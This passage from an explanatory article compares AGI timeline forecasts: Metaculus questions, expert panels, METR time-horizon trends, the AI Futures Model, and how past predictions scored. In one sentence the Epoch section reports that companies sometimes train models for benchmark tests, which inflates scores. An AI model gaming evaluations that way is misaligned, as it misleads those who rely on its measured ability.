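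Even then, forecasters with good records disagreed. The tournament's superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31%. The questions differ, and ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but those differences probably don't fully explain a thirtyfold gap.

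### Metaculus and its two AGI questions

Metaculus is a forecasting website that anyone can join for free. Participants earn points for accuracy and can revise their forecasts at any time. The site combines the forecasts into a community median, giving recent ones more weight. Most of the AGI dates that journalists quote come from two of its questions.

The "weak" question dates from January 2020. The user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, specified one unified system that can do four things:

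- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

The "strong" question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), followed in August. It requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio as well as text, in which judges try to expose it as a machine. The system must also average 90% on a broad test of academic knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. It must have enough robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car.

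| When Metaculus showed the median | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2051 | about 2070 |
| 2022 | 2028 | mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Winter 2024–25 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | April 2030 |

The median forecast for strong AGI had its largest recorded change in the year to 2023, when it became about 25 years earlier, according to The Decoder. It has since moved about three years later and then earlier again. The median for weak AGI has stayed one to two years away for most of the past two years. In 2023 the crowd expected weak AGI in January 2026, and that month passed without it. In mid-2026 the Metaculus median was June 2028, and a few months later it was September 2027.

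Some of the weak question's delay may come from the testing it requires rather than from what AI can do. Leading models can now do far harder mathematics than the SAT, but a single system has to meet every condition, and somebody has to run the Turing test and the Atari game under the stated rules. The median is therefore partly a forecast of when someone will run those tests.

In the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasts on the strong version of its question on general AI had a median of November 2030 and a middle range of March 2028 to October 2036. By November 2026, the median had moved to 15 April 2030.

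### Why 2030 and 2050 can both be reasonable

LEAP's median date, unlike Metaculus's, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so the twenty-year gap between them understates the difference. LEAP's median expert gives a 20% chance that AGI will not arrive by then, whereas Metaculus forecasters in early 2025 gave only a 1.7% chance to dates after 2199. Without the condition, the gap is wider, with a median of 2030 for Metaculus and the late 2050s for LEAP.

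Much of this comes from the difference between the two definitions. A machine could pass Barnett's four tests and still be a poor lawyer, because lawyers have to follow a case for months, deal with clients and notice when their instructions make no sense. LEAP's definition covers nearly all of that work, in every desk occupation, at a level only one professional in ten reaches. It does not require a robot, as Barnett's tests do, so a system could in principle meet LEAP's standard first. But developers can target a fixed list of tests more easily than a standard covering every desk job.

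The dates of the forecasts matter as well. The 2022 tournament used criteria much like those of the strong Metaculus question, and its superforecasters' median of 2060 was close to Metaculus's 2057 that year. Metaculus's open crowd could respond to new evidence at once, and a year later, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, its median was 2031. Timing explains less of the present gap, because LEAP's experts answered in spring 2026 and the Metaculus medians have moved by only a few years since 2023.

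The remaining difference may come from who makes the forecasts. Volunteers who follow an AGI question for years are probably more interested in AGI than average, and perhaps more inclined to expect it. LEAP can adjust for its invitees' ties, but Metaculus has no invitation list to compare its users with.

Past accuracy does not settle which group's AGI forecasts to trust. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, published by EconoTimes (2026), reports that across about a million resolved questions on four platforms, forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. Those forecasts covered periods of hours to years, while AGI forecasts can cover decades. The tournament's superforecasters and experts scored about equally on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which gives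 little reason to prefer either group's AGI date. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts from five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

LEAP's date is more relevant to someone deciding whether to train as an accountant, because it concerns whether machines can do that job. The strong Metaculus date is more useful as an early warning of a versatile machine, whose effect on jobs could take years longer to appear. AI forecasters may soon provide a third estimate. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well this success carries over to other kinds, including conditional questions like LEAP's.

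## Models that extrapolate measured trends

Trend models, unlike surveys and panels, calculate a date from measurements of AI or of the resources behind it. The forecaster picks a quantity, estimates how fast it is growing, chooses the level that counts as the milestone, and calculates when the trend would reach it. If the quantity is now H, doubles every d months and has to reach M, the wait is d × log₂(M/H) months.

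Setting the milestone M at half its true level brings the forecast date forward by only one doubling time, because the wait depends on the logarithm of M, whereas halving the doubling time halves the whole wait. Forecasters still have to use judgment to choose M, because nobody has yet built an AGI and measured it.

### Biological anchors

For years, forecasters usually extrapolated growth in compute. In 1999 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second and combined this with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. According to Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, this calculation produced his 2029 date for human-level AI.

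Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced a much more detailed version in 2020. Her "biological anchors" were estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative AI, one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The lowest anchor was the computation in a human lifetime of learning, which is 10²⁴ operations if the brain performs 10¹⁵ per second and a person learns for about 10⁹ seconds (some 32 years). The highest, about 10⁴¹ operations, was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Several others, for training a network roughly the size of a brain, fell between these.

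Cotra weighted each anchor, then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, training methods would improve and budgets would grow, to estimate when somebody could afford the computation. Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

The highest anchor is 10¹⁷ times the lowest, so the date depended heavily on the weights, which Cotra chose using her own judgment. Companies have since trained models with well over 10²⁴ operations without producing AGI, so the lowest anchor was too low for the methods they used. Developers may also be able to afford the computation without knowing how to use it. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026 compute-based models gave central estimates in the 2030s. Cotra now works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Many forecasters now start from METR's measurements instead of comparisons with the brain.

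### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and describes its current method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

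P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, a reflects the AI's general ability, and b determines how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon, log₂ t = a/b. At the 80% horizon, success is four times as likely as failure, so log₂ t = (a − ln 4)/b. The 80% horizon is therefore always shorter than the 50% horizon.

An AI's two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

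The error bars on METR's estimates have widened as AI models have approached the limit of what its tasks can measure. In early 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

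The main cause is a shortage of long tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), only about 230 tasks covered the range from one second to more than 20 hours, and none took longer than 30 hours. The choice of curve also matters. METR's standard curve is highly sensitive to how well an AI does on very easy tasks, which tends to make the slope too shallow. For recent models, reasonable alternatives would lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

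The human completion times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. But the slope would be wrong if the error grew with task length. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, whose times would make those tasks seem shorter than they are for a typical professional.

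Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the past growth in time horizons may have come from crossing this easier range. Elsewhere, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. That gives some support to extrapolation, but nobody can check whether the pattern continues beyond the longest tasks.

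METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, they were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*. The same article predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and cannot expand it as quickly once it takes up a sizeable share of their compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster progress on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

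METR published a new version of its tests on 20 November 2026, with far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. In one task the models had to design new tests of AI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

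### From three hours to a working month

In May 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, for an Anthropic model. A milestone of one working month, or 167 hours, is 54 times as long, so reaching it would take 5.75 doublings. That would be 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 40 months if it doubles every seven. The table repeats the calculation for longer milestones.

| Milestone at 80% success | Doublings needed | Date if each takes 4 months | Date if each takes 7 months |
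|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | January 2030 | September 2032 |

An error in the starting point affects the forecast dates less than the choice of milestone or doubling time does. If a different curve raised the starting point from 3.1 hours to 6.2, each date would be only four or seven months earlier, depending on the doubling time.

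The table assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling instead took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a working month after 18 months and three working years after 27. Infinitely many doublings would take 40 months in total, so the horizon would become infinite in September 2029.

An AI's time horizon might become infinite, meaning that there is no task length at which it usually fails. Someone who can plan a one-year project, notice mistakes and recover from them can probably manage a three-year project too, and the same might be true of an AI with those skills. But when METR compared curves using models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

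Even an AI with a working-month horizon would not be AGI. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer cannot score. The human times are also those of someone new to a project, such as a freelancer. An employee who already knows the project would be faster. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people who share the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce. METR expects horizons for different kinds of paid work to vary by several powers of ten.

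### The AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In a note added later, the group explained that 2027 was their most likely year when they published the scenario, and that their medians were somewhat later.

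The group's AI Futures Model first forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning AI that programs well enough that an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Progress in the model depends on effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Originally, the forecasters chose the time horizon an Automated Coder would need and used METR's trend to estimate the effective compute needed to reach that horizon. The model also accounts for AI speeding up AI research.

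In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. On 2 April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Because of new measurements, both now thought that horizons were doubling faster, every 4 months in Kokotajlo's view and every 4.5 in Lifland's, instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

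Four months later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that this approach had "huge weaknesses". They did not know what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, and the answer can change the forecast date enormously. The update therefore added two other ways to estimate the effective compute needed, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on AI companies' revenue.

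The coding method is their favourite. If AI makes programmers u times as fast, the simple version assumes that the extra speed, u − 1, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Raising the required speed-up to 32, as the full model does, delays the date by less than four months, so uncertainty about the milestone affects the forecast much less than it does with time horizons.

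The present speed-up is harder to establish. METR found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 in a February study, but considered this an underestimate because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of 4 in April, but they may well have overestimated. With Kokotajlo's other figures unchanged, a speed-up of 1.04 gives a forecast of spring 2030, and 4 gives September 2027.

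Experiments could narrow this range. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a small pilot with a single task, and because it compared two AIs, it does not measure how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

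Unlike survey answers, revenue reflects what customers are willing to pay for. But it also depends on prices and competition, and its recent growth cannot last. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been rising tenfold a year and had passed $10 billion by the April update. Four more years at that pace would take it to $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and his co-authors found somewhat encouraging. But all three methods use the same model of effective compute, and the same people chose the inputs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

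| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

The August medians are based on companies going as fast as is technically feasible, and the ranges around them are wide. Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% dates were January 2027 and April 2030, and Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070. The third author, Brendan Halstead, had a median of January 2029. Press reports still repeat the longer AGI timeline from January 2026, and the *AI 2027* website still links to that month's forecast as the latest.

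The November forecast is for a harder milestone, when a company would rather have its research done by AIs alone than by the world's best human team working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which would easily count as AGI, will arrive before 2028.

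Their main reason was a METR report that estimated AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, largely because of AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This was very unlikely under their August model, and even Kokotajlo's version gave it less than a 4% chance by November. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and in these the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

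This filtering works if the model is sound. But a result so unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model may be wrong, and the futures that match the result are among the most extreme the model can produce. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that the METR report covers only AI research, so it provides no evidence that AI would quickly master other fields. More compute for experiments could also explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. The self-reports are weak evidence too. Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of up to 12-fold in informal polls, but OpenAI's median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, which Tadepalli calculates implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold.

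### Erdil's case for longer timelines

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made the best-known argument against very short timelines. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, which points to around 2045. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 debate, he had estimated 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, while Cotra had estimated 13 and Kokotajlo 4. His date therefore moved from about 2063 to about 2045 in a year and a half, although the milestones differ slightly. He expected the economic effects later, with a median of 2055–2060 for US growth above 5% a year, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

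Erdil saw no trend that would lead to full automation within two or three years. He also doubted that AI could cause runaway progress by improving software alone. His third argument relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as seeing and moving, and do well at things people find hard, such as chess. Erdil expects this to hold AI back once companies try to use it as an independent agent. An AI may write excellent code and still fail as an employee because it loses track of a project after a few weeks or misunderstands what a colleague wants.

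Events since April 2025 have weakened the first argument, at least for programming. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that estimate was much too low. The METR report on Anthropic is some evidence against the second argument, though it does not show that the acceleration will keep growing.

METR's other measurements partly address the third objection. It found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though at different levels. If AI's horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in programming but doubles just as fast, that field is 6.6 doublings behind, a delay of 27 months at a four-month doubling time and 47 months at seven. In that case Moravec's paradox would delay AGI by a few years. A delay of decades would require some necessary abilities to improve much more slowly than programming has.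 This is possible, because progress has been fastest where computers can check the answers, and forecasters have much less data on other work.

### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work by giving AI models tasks from its own employees' work. The first round had six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The leading models averaged 65% when Epoch graded them by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

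In November Epoch tested six newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on its index of benchmark results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models matched a contractor, however.

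Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is. Designers often set the difficulty by what earlier AIs could do rather than what people can do. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for the test. Epoch's test is small and covers only one research organisation's work, so forecasters cannot get a growth rate from it. But the 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal index scores is good evidence that benchmarks miss something employers would care about.

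Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap for research tasks. He used newer models' benchmark results to extend METR's 80% horizons to them. The resulting estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the 3.1 hours in the earlier example were also 33 times too long, the horizon would need five more doublings to reach a working month, which would move the forecast dates from April 2028 and September 2029 to December 2029 and September 2032. Even these dates could be too early, because Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR extrapolation implied.

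## How past forecasts have scored, and why current ones differ

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, but people have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since 1950, and some of the dates they gave have passed. Forecasters have also made many shorter-term predictions, about test scores, company revenue and mathematical proofs, whose outcomes are now known.

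### Old predictions of human-level AI

One theory is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had predicted that people would upload their minds to computers. Most expected this to happen around the time they themselves turned 70. The writer Kevin Kelly later called the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, but his evidence was anecdotal.

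*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the law on a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The predictor's lifespan could be estimated for 55 of these 95. Only 12 of the 55 dates fell within five years either side of the predictor's expected death, so the law fails as a general rule, though it may fit some individuals.

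The evidence better supports the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, and the 15 whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. This suggests that "about twenty years" is partly a habit, perhaps because it is close enough to be interesting but too far away for anyone to be proved wrong soon. Armstrong used the midpoint of any range, so Hinton's five to twenty years would count as 12, somewhat sooner than the usual answer.

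The paper is best known for concluding that experts' predictions look no different from those of non-experts. That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The column that Armstrong and Sotala read as "expert" recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Several people, including Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

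Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation and found that 54% of those from AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The data are sparse, but Müller and Bostrom's poll also found earlier dates among people who attended AGI conferences. Neither result shows which group is more accurate.

### Forecasts that came due by 2025

Questions with near deadlines are a better test. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included four questions on AI's test scores and mathematical ability that had resolved by mid-2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7% and subject experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The worst miss was AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, to which superforecasters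 had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. So their mistake about AI did not come from a general tendency to expect slow technological progress. Individual participants also did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

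People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI scored the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
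| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers and technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were unusually bullish, with half expecting HLMI by 2030, yet they guessed only about half of the true revenue. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. They also gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for cyberattacks, for weapons such as biological ones, and for AI acting autonomously. All three ratings rose. Those answers have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

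The *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, so a predicted year of progress took about 18 months. They later raised this estimate to 75%, and by August 2026 they gave a range of 70% to 90%. They were grading their own work, but they published each prediction with its result.

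Todd (2026) compares the widest range of forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concludes that, over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggests that the leaders' predictions for six months ahead usually came true in six to 18 months.

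Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, scored his own forecasts. He had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected, but it had reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, AI scored 53% by the end of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a quarter of superforecasters had expected 60% or more on the test's hardest problems by 2030, but the median forecast was low.

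Todd's ranking covers a period of unusually fast AI progress, which favors anyone who habitually predicts fast progress. In a slow period, the same company leaders might have ranked last.

### Two forecasts that AI overtook

In its spring 2026 survey, LEAP asked for forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

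The experts' forecast implied 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or one every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the trend. Horizons had recently been doubling every four months. At that rate they would have reached about 6.4 hours by the end of the year, and Todd forecast six. The panel seems to have expected progress to return to its older, slower pace. Mythos may also have been an unusually strong model, since Lifland and colleagues put it above Anthropic's long-term trend.

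The experts' next forecast looks even more doubtful. Their median year for AI to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, while superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. The horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, so it needs less than one and a half doublings to reach eight. Even if each doubling took seven months, AI would get there by early 2027.

The second example is about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics that each carried a $1 million prize. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The median for 2030 was 20% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Researchers had been more sceptical. Todd cites a December 2024 survey, more recent than the one behind the 2047 date for HLMI, in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an open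 problem of this kind.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). In September, OpenAI had released an AI solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids.

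A single event cannot prove that a 20% probability was wrong. But if the experts had spread that 20% evenly over the years to 2030, only about 5% would have fallen before the end of November 2026. Todd did no better, giving a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was right, though Gary Marcus dismissed his July 2025 prediction as "pure fantasy".

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an event nobody could date. They distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea. If AGI still needs a new idea, its date is as hard to forecast as the date of that proof, and it could arrive earlier or later than people expect.

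Forecasters can still disagree about whether this counts as AI solving the problem. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its median forecast in mid-2026 was December 2035, though only 17 people had taken part. Alpöge's work with Claude has so far met neither condition.

### Predictions that came too soon

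Some of the most famous predictions about AI were far too early. In 2016 Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Between 2014 and 2023, the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as a miss based on jobs, but Hinton's claim was about ability. Even if an AI could read scans better than radiologists, they could still be needed to see patients and discuss treatments. Hinton's advice was still bad, because it depended on the jobs disappearing.

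Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce. The Ledger counts all three as misses. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions, and the only success was a bet by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025.

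That 20% success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because the Ledger deliberately collects the "loudest" ones. Grades can also depend on how a forecast is worded and who grades it. Lifland and Kokotajlo rated their own prediction that AI would "function more like employees" in 2025 as fairly accurate, although it resembles Altman's prediction.

The forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress were mostly about test scores and mathematics, while several that overestimated it were about jobs or all of human intelligence. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and GDP by now. The record is therefore a reason to expect new abilities sooner than most panels do, but not to expect the economy to change just as early.

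### The main forecasts compared

Company leaders still give some of the earliest dates for AGI. Wladawsky-Berger contrasts LEAP's forecasts with those of leaders who expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is more cautious, estimating five to ten years.

Benaich (2026), who invests in AI companies, reviews the field each autumn and grades his predictions from the previous year. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, he graded two of those ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the last of Benaich's nine new predictions is simply "AGI 2027", with no definition. Benaich's rule is that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them, but "AGI 2027" has none. Whatever happens, some people will probably say by the end of 2027 that AGI exists, and Benaich could reasonably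 grade himself either way.

The table orders forecasts by date. The Automated Coder rows come from the August update by Lifland and colleagues. That milestone may arrive well before AGI.

| Source | Made | Milestone | Median or stated date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders, in Wladawsky-Berger | 2025 | Human-level AI | 2026–2029 | None given |
| Benaich | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | None given |
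| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | None given |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | 10–90%: January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 | 10–90%: January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 | 10–90%: June 2027 to October 2070 |
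| Metaculus, strong question | November 2026 | Four tests, one of them robotic | April 2030 | Middle half: March 2028 to October 2036 (earlier reading) |
| AI Digest survey, in Epoch AI | Around the start of 2025 | HLMI | 2030 | 90% of respondents expected it by 2040 |
| Hassabis | 2025 | AGI | 2030–2035 | None given |
| Hinton | August 2025 | AGI | 2030–2045 | None given |
| Erdil | April 2025 | All remote work | About 2045 | None given |
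| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AGI, non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 | 80% chance before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | Middle half: 2039 to 2065 |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | FAOL | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |

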